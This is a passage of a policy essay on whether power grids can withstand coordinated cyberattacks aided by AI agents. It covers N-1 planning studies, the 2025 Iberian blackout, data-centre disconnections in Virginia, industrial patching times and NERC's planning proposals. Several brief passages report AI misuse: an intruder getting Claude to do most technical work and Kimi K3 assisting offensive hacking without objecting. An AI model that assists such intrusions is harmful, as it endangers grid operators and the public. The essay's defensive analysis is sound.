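In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues at Arizona State University (2021) found that attacks designed in earlier work fail on a grid run to the N-1 rule, because that work had modelled the software's response inaccurately. The team then gave a simulated attacker an accurate model and knowledge of the whole system, and tested the attacks on an invented network of 2,000 nodes that resembles the Texas grid. The falsified data still produced only overloads that would appear if some other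 component failed. To do physical harm, the attacker had to control a large share of the measurements and physically cause that failure. The team concluded that physical harm was conceivable but would take "an extremely sophisticated attacker".

In the three-line example, N-1 operation helps because each line normally carries about 267 MW out of a possible 400. False readings would have to mislead operators by about 133 MW per line before anything overheated. A smaller deception would not interrupt the city's supply, but it would use up some of the capacity reserved for the next failure, leaving the grid less secure than its operators believed.

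*Revealing Vulnerability of N-1 Secure Power Systems to Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Zhou, Liu and Abiri Jahromi, 2022) reached a more worrying result. (This is not the Zhou who led PLCBench.) The study simulated a physical attack combined with cyberattacks on three standard test networks of 14, 57 and 118 nodes, all run to the N-1 rule. After the attack, the networks could lose further components, and in some cases the losses cascaded.

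The two papers' results are fairly consistent, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Chu and colleagues found that falsified data does little harm unless something also fails physically, and the second study began with a physical failure. After a physical loss, operators can prepare for the next one only if they know what state the grid is in. Both papers therefore support relying on the N-1 rule to protect against false data alone, but not when physical losses and bad information occur together.

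Neither study can show how a real grid would behave. The three small test networks are based on parts of the American grid in the early 1960s, whereas a planning model of a large interconnection today has tens of thousands of nodes. Small networks have fewer alternative paths for power, so simulations on them may overstate how easily losses spread. Simulated attackers also tend to be unrealistically skilled, because researchers give them full knowledge of the network and let a computer find their best move.

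Other simplifications make the models too optimistic. Real relays sometimes have the wrong settings, and power plants don't always do what the rules require. Both studies also focus on overloaded lines, although a grid can collapse without overloading any. Accidents are useful evidence because they involve the whole grid, including the equipment that nobody modelled correctly.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

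At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. In October 2025, the panel's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the official summary, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and describes it as the first of its kind.

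The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines but does no useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators twice had to calm oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between regions. Their measures worked, but they also reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage. Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. Relays began to disconnect plants because the voltage was too high. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power,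 which raised the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides for the press, lists three large disconnections of 355, 727 and 928 MW within about 20 seconds. About two seconds later, the Iberian Peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

Digital Substation, a trade publication, notes that the system had been N-1 secure that morning by the operators' calculations. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), wrote that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". That is true of the number of failures, but the first of the three large losses came from a single transformer disconnecting, which is the kind of event that N-1 lists include. Rising voltage caused the later losses, and a study would have had to predict them from how the plants behaved.

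The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that its daily studies always assumed that generators would follow the voltage rules. But the panel found that some conventional power stations had not provided the required support, and that relays at many plants had settings that didn't match the rules. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. A simulation that used the required settings would have shown those plants staying connected. Studying more contingencies would not have corrected this error, because it was in the model used to study all of them.

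Red Eléctrica, which had an interest in blaming generators, said its own voltage equipment had worked correctly. The panel, whose job was not to assign liability, described weaknesses on both sides. Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control, and reported that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain and so have interests opposed to the grid operator's. The review also warns that day-ahead and real-time simulations help only if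 the models are accurate and somebody reruns them when conditions change, a more general point that is hard to dispute.

The blackout had several shared causes that no map of the grid would show. One was the Spanish rule that tied reactive power to output at wind and solar plants across the country. Several conventional generators seemed to be running on their manufacturers' default settings, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Data from two inverter makers also showed rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems.

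Load shedding also failed to help. The schemes in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further, because the lines then carry even less power. The panel's simulations showed that extra spinning machinery would not have kept the two countries in step with the rest of Europe, but that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A grid can therefore have plenty of spare generation and still have too little capacity to control voltage.

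With no attacker interfering, Portugal's transmission grid took just under 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 15 and a half. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid on their own failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas, with help from France and Morocco. Telephone failures at some distribution companies and power stations slowed the work.

The blackout weakens the sceptics' argument about margins, since a grid that had passed its N-1 checks collapsed within about half a minute of the first large disconnection. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the voltage was already high and poorly controlled when the plants began to disconnect, and the same losses might have done little on a day when it was under better control. An attacker who didn't know the state of the grid would need luck to strike at such a moment, though agents that made attempts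 easier would improve the odds by allowing more of them.

### Data centres that disconnect together

The American grid has had a milder version of the same problem, involving customers rather than power plants. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure on a line in Northern Virginia caused a fault, and relays correctly took the line out of service, an ordinary N-1 event. Nearby data centres then switched to backup generators because their protective equipment had detected a voltage disturbance.

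According to PJM, the grid operator, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, within the 30 allowed. Voltage and frequency swung widely, but PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

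This loss was larger than the roughly 2.5 gigawatts of generation that Spain lost before its grid collapsed. PJM's demand that morning was about three times that of Spain and Portugal combined, which explains some of the difference in outcome. PJM had also lost demand rather than generation, and turning generators down is usually easier than replacing them. In both cases, rising voltage made more equipment disconnect, but in Virginia the process stopped after the second wave. It is hard to predict from size alone whether a loss will spread, because that also depends on what was lost and the condition of the grid.

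The data centres were in many buildings and presumably had several owners. They disconnected from the grid together because they reacted in similar ways to the same disturbance. "These data centers are too sensitive," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. Wind and solar plants once had the same fault, and PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

Planners had two clear warnings when about 1,500 MW of data centre demand left the same part of the grid in July 2024 and about the same amount left in February 2025. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) states that companies generally lacked adequate processes for handling risks from data centres and similar customers.

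The alert asks planners to look for credible contingencies in which the combined loss of data centres would break planning limits, and to add them to their simulation files. It also asks them to collect the equipment settings that determine when a data centre disconnects. The two requests address separate weaknesses, so a planner who adds the loss of a line but models the data centres as ordinary customers would still get the wrong answer, much as Red Eléctrica did with its generators.

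Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring its advice. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of firmer standards by the end of 2026. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the proposals had cleared the industry vote by mid-October. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM expects that rules requiring data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances will follow in 2027.

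NERC took 22 months after the July 2024 loss to ask planners to include such events in their files, and a rule that addresses the cause will take about three years. The delay was tolerable because the early losses did little harm, but planners can't count on having two mild events before a coordinated attack.

### One manufacturer, many wind farms

Planners could try to list shared causes in advance. NERC's 2023 white paper, for example, includes a study of how a compromised wind turbine manufacturer could affect the grid. More generally, planners can define a contingency by the equipment's manufacturer as well as its location.

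Suppose a region has 50 wind farms of 100 MW each, and one manufacturer supplied 20 of them. A conventional contingency list has a separate entry for each farm, so the planner simulates losing them one at a time and finds that losing 100 MW barely affects the grid. If the planner treats the manufacturer as a shared cause, the 20 farms become one entry with a loss of up to 2,000 MW, 20 times the largest loss on the conventional list.

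This method is deliberately pessimistic. Some owners will have isolated their farms from the manufacturer's network, some turbines will be under repair, and the wind seldom blows at full strength everywhere. An attack might also leave the turbines running. The 5,800 turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 kept generating, and so did the Polish farms in 2025. If a grid survives the simulated loss of all 20 farms under a range of conditions, its planner can reasonably turn to other problems. If it doesn't, the planner has reason to find out how likely such a complete loss is before concluding that the region needs a new transmission line.

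The Iberian blackout suggests that a simulation of losing 20 wind farms should include changes in voltage as well as the lost power, because those changes can make other plants disconnect. A study that only replaced the missing megawatts might find that the grid could withstand a loss that would cause it to fail in practice. It might also underestimate what the grid can withstand, if the remaining plants control voltage better than they do in the model.

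### Studies that could settle the question

Planners in each region would first need to group equipment by what it shares, such as a manufacturer, a software supplier, a remote maintenance firm or a communications network. They would then simulate the loss of each group at different times of year and with different equipment already out for repair. The simulations should follow voltage and frequency second by second and use the settings actually installed on relays, so someone has to check them. The Iberian panel recommended such checks for generators.

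Planning models also need testing. A region that has had a large disturbance could run its model from the conditions just before the event and check whether it reproduces what happened. If a model of Northern Virginia doesn't reproduce the data centres' disconnection on July 22, nobody should trust its predictions about 20 wind farms. In its alert, NERC asks transmission owners to install recorders that capture how data centres behave during disturbances, which would supply some of the measurements needed for these tests. In Spain, recorders were too sparse for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations.

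Publishing the detailed results would be reckless, because an attacker could use them to learn which losses the grid can't absorb. Aggregate results would still answer most of the question. A regulator could publish the share of cases in which the grid stayed within its limits, the share in which some customers lost power, and the share in which the losses spread, without naming any region, supplier or piece of equipment. It could also give a rough range for recovery time.

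NERC can already collect sensitive answers like these through a Level 3 alert, by combining companies' replies into an anonymised report for FERC. The questions in the May alert would be of little use, though, because most are about how much work the changes will take and when a company plans to make them. A company could truthfully say that it now studies combined losses without saying whether its grid survived them in those studies.

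Outsiders can't check aggregate figures, and a utility may prefer a result that doesn't oblige it to spend money. Independent reviewers with access to the full studies could reduce this problem, as they do for the substation studies under CIP-014. They would need to check closely which cases a planner left out, because a region that studied only small groups of equipment could report that its grid survived every case it studied.

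If almost all the groups in most regions proved survivable, even under pessimistic assumptions, sceptics would have good grounds for saying that the grid's margins limit what an attacker's agents can achieve. If the losses often spread, the argument about attackers' skill would matter much more, because little else would prevent a successful attack on many sites from causing a large blackout. The most likely result is probably a mixture in which a few shared suppliers account for most of the dangerous cases, which would at least show planners where to spend money first.

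## Are weaknesses fixed faster than they are exploited?

An intruder can use one flaw at many sites only until the owners fix it. People who think AI favours defenders expect models to find flaws early enough for owners to fix them before attackers exploit them. Those who expect more coordinated attacks reply that power companies fix industrial equipment too slowly to benefit. Both sides can point to measurements, but few come from power grids.

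### Why industrial repairs take so long

Restarting a turbine's controller to install an update could stop the turbine if it is running, so owners usually wait until they shut the plant down for maintenance. Where two relays protect a power line, a utility can update one while the other stays in service. If there is only one relay, the utility has to take the line out of service first. In the earlier example of three lines feeding a city, the remaining two could deliver only 400 MW between them under the N-1 rule. Utilities therefore do this work when demand is low, and on only a few lines at a time.

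Engineers also have to check that the new software still does everything the old software did, because a mistake could make a relay open a breaker for no reason or fail to open it during a fault. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, recommends that security staff plan updates closely with engineering teams. A utility that installed every update everywhere on the day of release could cause the kind of common-cause failure it was trying to prevent. Siemens Energy's *Overexposed and underprepared* mentions the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

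Manufacturers often have to approve changes to their equipment, and an owner who changes it without approval may lose technical support. Manufacturers no longer write updates for some old devices, so the only fix is to replace them.

*I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examined what owners can do in the meantime. It reviewed nearly 1,400 entries on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only two were in products classed as industrial control software, but the paper estimated that 65% could be present in operational technology, because control rooms also run ordinary operating systems and web browsers. Manufacturers offered a specific alternative to updating for only 13% of the flaws.

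### How the measured times compare

Several organisations have measured how quickly flaws are exploited or fixed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises Mandiant's investigations of break-ins during 2025. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how soon flaws reach the US government's list, and *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026) gives Dragos' figure for how soon somebody publishes an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw). On repairs, CyberScoop reports a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet, and SecurityWeek describes a study of the software behind operators' screens.

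| What the researchers timed | Systems covered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a fix to first use by attackers, 2025 | All kinds | Average of about −7 days | Kutscher |
| Publication of a flaw to its place on the US list, 2025 | All kinds | Median of 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Disclosure to a public exploit, 2025 | Industrial | Median of 24 days | Sivesind |
| Detection to full repair, November 2024 to October 2025 | All kinds | Median of 43 days | CyberScoop |
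| Disclosure to installing a fixed version, published 2017 | Industrial | Fewer than 30% of devices within 60 days | Wang and colleagues |
| Manufacturer's time to release a fix, 2015–16 | Operators' screens | Average of about 150 days | SecurityWeek |

Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers often used a flaw before its maker had released a fix. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. When attackers use a flaw before a fix exists, quicker maintenance by a utility does nothing about it until the maker releases one.

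But Mandiant counted only the flaws that attackers used, and attackers use very few. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) found 2,203 serious industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025, of which attackers are confirmed to have used 29. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of its annual review, rated only 3% of industrial flaws as needing immediate action and 71% as able to wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures. A utility that can tell which flaws matter therefore doesn't have to fix every flaw quickly.

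AI could weaken this argument. Attackers have ignored most industrial flaws partly because turning each one into a working attack took skilled labour. If agents did much of that work and the share of flaws used rose from 1.3% to 10%, attackers would use 220 flaws over two years, or about two a week, instead of 29.

Repairs had already fallen behind attacks before the current generation of AI agents. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, and Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Even so, the median repair time in Verizon's study rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, and the share of flaws on the US list that organisations had fully repaired fell from 38% to 26%.

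Recent repair times for power companies are much harder to find. Tenable reports that energy companies and utilities were among the slowest to fix one flaw in network equipment that spies had exploited in 2024. The two studies of industrial repair times in the table are about a decade old. Owners who leave industrial devices visible on the internet may be less careful than most, so a well-run utility could do considerably better than the 2017 figure.

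Suppose each power station installs updates only during one planned outage a year, and the outages are spread evenly over the year. A manufacturer discloses a flaw and releases a fix on the same day. After 24 days, the median time for a public exploit to appear, about 7% of the stations have the fix and 93% are still exposed. If AI cut that time to one day, the exposed share would rise only slightly, to almost 100%. Faster exploitation matters more in office networks, where many companies fix flaws within weeks and where intruders usually start.

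POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) makes a more dramatic comparison, between the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a flaw and the months that utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy, which contributed the article, sells cybersecurity services to utilities. The two figures don't show whether utilities fix flaws quickly enough to prevent attacks, because recovery is the return to normal after an attack has happened.

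The "months" also match a survey by Siemens Energy and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which recovery took seven months on average, though only 5.1% of the people contacted gave usable answers. A 2025 survey by the SANS Institute found much quicker recoveries. It reports that nearly one in five industrial incidents took more than a month to remedy, and Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* adds that 22% took two to seven days. The surveys may define recovery differently, but seven months looks more like a bad case than a typical one.

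### Substitutes for repair

Owners who can't update a device can make it harder to reach. Huff and colleagues worked out 252 substitute measures for 198 of the flaws they had reviewed. The most common was separating networks, so that an office computer can't connect directly to a controller. The team expected more than half of the measures to be highly effective but didn't test them. Staff training did poorly by comparison, because attackers can use nearly three quarters of the flaws relevant to industrial sites without any mistake by staff.

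Unlike updates, separation works against flaws that nobody has disclosed yet. It also limits how much equipment one intruder can reach.

Taking a device off the public internet is even cheaper, and US agencies recommended it after the Iranian-affiliated attacks on industrial controllers. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, counted nearly 20 million devices related to operational technology that were visible on the internet. In a coordinated attack, an intruder's agents can try huge numbers of such devices without first breaking into each owner's office network.

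Many intruders don't need a software flaw. Dragos found compromised login details for remote access in 73% of all the incidents it has responded to. Software updates don't stop someone who logs in with a valid password, but multi-factor authentication often does. In a survey of 300 security chiefs, summarised in Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026), none of those responsible for critical infrastructure required it for everyone, compared with 35% in finance. NERC does not yet require multi-factor authentication at low-impact sites.

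Monitoring helps when the other measures fail. Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its assessments, while Sivesind reports that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have any. Companies that hire Dragos are probably more careful than average, which would explain much of the difference. Defenders also have to act on what monitoring shows. In the earlier example of agents that break into ten sites a month, defenders had about a month to evict them from each site. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days for all intrusions but 122 days for espionage, which resembles the patient preparation a coordinated attack would need.

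These substitutes depend on software too. Mandiant found that espionage groups concentrate on routers and remote-access equipment, which companies seldom monitor closely. If many utilities separate their networks with the same make of firewall, a flaw in it becomes another shared cause of failure. However, a utility can usually update a firewall without stopping a turbine. Poor installation seems to be a bigger problem, since Dragos found weak separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. Dragos sells help with network separation, but its figure is consistent with the slow progress of the CIP standards.

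### Who can use the strongest models

Staged access to models such as Mythos gives selected defenders a temporary head start in finding flaws. AISI noted in May that "access to today's controlled capabilities may diffuse over time", and it later estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months.

Whether that is long enough depends on repair times. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they get a new model, the manufacturer writes a fix within a month, and each power station installs it at its next annual outage. By the time open-weight models catch up, a quarter to a half of the stations have the fix. If the manufacturer needs five months, as the makers of operators' screens did in 2015 and 2016, the share is at most a sixth and may be zero. Attackers who can use a strong model some other way, such as a state that has built its own, might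 not have to wait.

Developers of closed models also train them to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor how customers use the models and close suspicious accounts. These controls are far from perfect, since the intruder in Monterrey got Claude to do most of the technical work. But an attacker who relies on a developer's service could lose access at any time, which matters most to someone who must keep dozens of intrusions going for months.

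Open-weight models remove that risk. CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards. They hardly needed to with Kimi K3, which helped with offensive hacking tasks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed quotes the British and American testers' conclusion that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it initial access. The office network of a small town's utility might well fit that description.

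Moonshot tried to limit this risk in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) called Moonshot's frank account of the reduction unusual for a model launch.

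The cut was probably small because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Anyone who downloads the weights may also be able to restore some of the lost skill by training the model further. Removing the material is still worth doing if it deters less capable attackers, but it doesn't give power companies much more time.

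Open-weight models can also help defenders. A small utility without early access can download one and run it on its own computers, without sending confidential substation drawings to another company.

### Staff and money

Early warning of a flaw does little to help a company that has nobody free to fix it. In the Siemens Energy survey, 62% of organisations had fewer than ten people working on the security of operational technology, and only 39% said they had the expertise to manage the threats themselves. About 45% already outsourced some of this work. Outsourcing gives small companies access to specialists, but if a contractor can log in to many companies' equipment, a security breach or mistake at that contractor could affect them all.

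American utilities have had less federal help. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reported in August that nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, had left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. The agency's acting director planned to hire 300.

A partial government shutdown that began in February 2026, the month the airstrikes on Iran started, made matters worse for a time. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security temporarily sent home two thirds of CISA's staff. CISA kept its 24-hour operations centre open and could still respond to imminent threats, but it suspended security assessments, training and exercises for local governments and private companies. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association, a trade group for gas utilities, said the association had started looking for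 replacements for federal programmes in 2025 "because we can't count on this to be there for us".

CISA's future size is uncertain. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, three times the number of people the agency planned to hire (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). An October strategy gives the agency a year to review its capabilities while it rebuilds (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

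CISA doesn't install updates at power stations, and large utilities can pay for most of the services it has suspended or ended, though small ones often can't. Some of CISA's work is hard for any single company to replace, such as warning everyone who owns a product about a flaw in it. EmberOT found that CISA published 20% more industrial advisories in 2025 than in 2024, but the share of known industrial flaws its advisories covered fell from 28.3% to 17.5%. That share will probably fall further if AI keeps finding flaws faster than CISA can hire people to assess them.

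### Trends that would favour each side

More frequent updates would help defenders most. If the power stations in the example could install updates every three months instead of once a year, a fix that took a month to write would reach all of them within four months. Open-weight models would not have caught up by then, even at the short end of AISI's estimate. Few owners would shut down a large power station four times a year just to update software, so this probably depends on manufacturers building controllers in pairs, which would let staff update one while the other runs the machine.

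Attackers would gain if open-weight models kept closing the gap. Another fall as large as the one AISI reported in July would leave a gap of two to four months. If it were two months, only a third of the stations would have the fix by the time open-weight models caught up, even with updates every three months. If other developers followed Moonshot and found a way to remove hacking skills so that users couldn't easily restore them, the gap in hacking could grow again even while open-weight models caught up in other areas.

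Deadlines could speed up some repairs. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports that in June CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the highest-risk flaws within three days, but only encouraged infrastructure operators to follow the same approach. Three days is unrealistic for a turbine controller but much more reasonable for the firewall in front of it. In the survey of security chiefs, 31% of those in critical infrastructure aimed to fix critical flaws within three days, compared with 61% in financial services.

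The existing figures can't show whether power companies are getting faster at fixing weaknesses, because nobody seems to publish their repair times regularly. Without naming products or sites, utilities could report the median time for a fix to reach their relays and power station controllers, and how many devices they protect by other means because no fix exists. A falling median would support the defenders' case. If it stayed near a year while open-weight models kept improving, defenders would have to rely mainly on separated networks, strong authentication and the grid's ability to withstand the attacks that got through.

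## Should grids be planned for coordinated attacks?

When an intruder reaches many sites before their owners can fix a flaw, customers depend on the grid's ability to keep working without those sites. North American rules don't require anyone to plan for coordinated attacks when building that ability. In 2023 NERC proposed adding such a requirement. The argument over its proposal predates today's AI agents and applies equally to human attackers, but agents may change how often planners should expect such losses, and so how much it makes sense to spend preparing for them.

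### NERC's five steps

NERC called its proposal cyber-informed transmission planning. According to Utility Dive, it has five steps: planners define coordinated attack scenarios, translate them into planning assessments, run the studies, identify corrective actions and carry them out.

The earlier example of 20 wind farms from one manufacturer shows how this could work. A utility's security staff may know that the manufacturer can log in to all 20 farms, while its planning engineers know what the farms contribute to the grid. The two teams agree that the farms could plausibly go offline at once. For the simulation, they decide which farms disconnect, in what season, and what other equipment is already out for repair. The planner runs the study like any other. If it shows overloads or unsafe voltages, both teams look for a fix, which might be a new transformer or a limit on what the manufacturer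 can change remotely. The owners then put the fix in place.

Most of the new work is deciding, before the simulation, what could fail together. The planner doesn't need to know how an intruder would get in. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, presented the framework as an alternative to trying to "bolt on security later".

NERC "strongly encouraged" planners to use the framework but could not compel them to, so it also proposed two changes to TPL-001, the planning standard. The first would require planners to study a wider range of coordinated attacks than the loss of two power stations, which is already on the standard's list of extreme events. The second would require them to adopt a corrective action plan if an attack caused serious failures in the study. Currently, they only have to evaluate possible remedies.

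Requiring utilities to fix problems would cost far more than requiring them to study them, and NERC would have to decide whether better security counts as a fix. A planning study assumes the loss has already happened, so stronger passwords at the wind farms wouldn't change the simulation. If the rule accepted them anyway, many utilities would choose them because they are cheap, and the grid would be no better able to withstand the loss. If it didn't, customers might pay for a new line to guard against an event that modest security improvements could have made very unlikely.

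### Little progress since 2023

NERC recommended pilot studies, but no utility seems to have published the results of one. Some may have run pilots privately, because published results would reveal which losses their networks can't absorb. The closest public work is academic. *Cyber-Informed Transmission Planning Incorporating Security Violations and Cascading* (Dilworth, Ten and Costa, 2025) simulates hypothetical combinations of cyber-related losses, calculates how power would flow afterwards, and describes these studies as a proof of concept. Such work can show that the calculations are feasible, but it can't show whether planners and security staff at a real company could agree on which scenarios to run.

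TPL-001 does not yet contain either change. The version in force predates the white paper, and its successor, TPL-001-6, deals with solar, wind and battery plants instead. Buchanan's July 2026 presentation of the CIP Roadmap listed new security rules and guidance but no changes to planning rules, partly because NERC had limited the exercise to the CIP standards.

Extreme weather has been treated differently from coordinated attacks. At a December 2024 meeting, NERC's board addressed coordinated attacks through the security controls in CIP-003-11, and extreme heat and cold through a planning standard. The security proposal had won more than 85% support in its first ballot, enough to skip the final one. The extreme-temperature project, which NERC set up under an order from FERC, includes corrective action plans for cases where the grid would not perform as required. FERC issued the order a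 month after NERC's white paper, and the planning standard took effect less than three years later.

Regulators can therefore require the industry to fix its vulnerabilities to a wide-area hazard, and can do so fairly quickly by the industry's standards. This was easier for heat and cold than it would be for coordinated attacks, because weather records show how severe past events were, whereas attackers can choose to avoid the places that have prepared.

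### Probability and cost

Engineers have decades of outage records for ordinary failures, but there is no agreed figure for the chance of a coordinated attack. In the CIP Roadmap, NERC (2026) acknowledged that objective data were often unavailable and that its staff had judged the impact of rare or new risks from similar past events or cautious assumptions.

A planner can manage without an exact probability, as long as it is clear whether a fix would pay for itself. Suppose a $500 million line would last 40 years and would prevent a blackout costing the region $5 billion. Ignoring interest, the line breaks even if the chance of such an attack is 0.25% a year:

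40 × 0.0025 × $5 billion = $500 million

In the earlier example, the chance of a common-cause loss was 0.1% in a peaceful year but averaged about 0.6% once years of open conflict were included. The line would prevent an expected $200 million of damage over its life at the lower figure and $1.2 billion at the higher one. Two careful planners could therefore disagree about whether to build it, depending on how likely they think a war is. The decision is easier when a line already nearly pays for itself by bringing in cheaper power, because protection against attacks then costs little extra.

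Customers pay for whatever the planners decide. If the owner collects a tenth of the line's cost each year from five million customers, each pays $10 a year. Most would hardly notice the charge for one line, but ten lines would add $100 to the annual bill. A large blackout can also spread beyond the region that paid to prevent it, so each region has some reason to wait for its neighbours to build first.

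Security controls are much cheaper. Even if all 1,673 companies subject to CIP-003-11 spent ten times what FERC expects the smallest to spend on complying with it, the total would be about $570 million, not much more than the one line in the example costs. But CIP-003-11 makes some break-ins less likely, while the line also helps after a storm, or after an attack that got past the controls.

### A list with no natural end

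Planners can prepare for storms by taking the worst one on record and adding a margin, but attackers can choose a combination of sites that nobody has studied. Planners who prepare the grid for every combination on one list may therefore have to draw up another.

*Towards Practical Physics-Informed ML Design and Evaluation for Power Grid* (2022) also describes a computing problem. Control rooms check the grid against a fixed list of single losses roughly every five to 30 minutes. The software is fast because the grid after one loss usually resembles the grid before it, so the calculation starts close to the answer. After many simultaneous losses, it starts much further away and may take too long. The paper proposes using machine learning to supply a better starting point. The delay is mainly a problem for operators, since planners have months to do their studies.

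Grouping equipment by shared supplier, contractor or network keeps the planner's list manageable. A region with 30 suppliers, contractors and networks that each reach many sites has 30 groups and 435 pairs of groups to test, far fewer than the number of pairs of individual components. But the list would omit attacks by someone who patiently gains access to unrelated sites, and AI agents could reduce the effort that takes.

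Some improvements help regardless of which sites fail, including correct relay settings, more equipment to control voltage, and accurate models for simulating the grid. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists two standards, effective April 1, 2026, on validating these models. Utilities can justify such improvements without agreeing on the probability of an attack, so it makes sense to do them first.

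### Why NERC opposed another study

In the proceeding that led to Order No. 918, FERC asked whether NERC should study newer threats to low-impact systems. NERC and six trade associations representing utilities and power producers opposed the idea.

NERC said it was already collecting information through the CIP Roadmap and an alert about remote access to the grid from other countries. It argued that another study would duplicate this work and interfere with its multi-year planning. The associations called a further study inefficient and counterproductive because the industry was already working on cloud security, AI, supply chains and internal network monitoring.

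Those are fair points about the demands on a small number of specialists' time. But the associations' members would also have had to pay for any new requirements resulting from a study. The work NERC cited also doesn't show whether the grid could withstand a coordinated attack, although the Roadmap's scoring did account for whether a risk could grow through shared technology or suppliers.

Michael Ravnitzky, one of the two individuals who wanted a stronger standard, had suggested that companies report anonymised figures on how well they detect and respond to intrusions, which would have supplied some of the data the Roadmap lacked. FERC ordered neither the study nor the reporting, although NERC told it that future work "will likely include studies" if more information is needed. All of this concerned threats and security controls, so FERC did not rule on whether to change TPL-001.

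### New lines and fewer critical sites

A new transmission line gives power another path when other equipment fails, whatever the cause, and an intruder can't disable it by logging in to a different site. Apart from cost, its main drawback is that large American lines often take about ten years to plan, permit and build, so a line proposed today wouldn't help against attacks in the next few years.

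Grid-enhancing technologies can help existing lines carry more power sooner. They include sensors that measure how much a line can safely carry in the current weather and devices that steer power towards lines with spare capacity. Berkeley Lab (2025) credits them with savings and better reliability, but notes that their value changes with grid conditions and that planning models often lack the detail to capture it. These devices are also operational technology, so a planner studying a cyberattack shouldn't count on them unless they would also be hard to reach for an intruder who had disabled the other sites.

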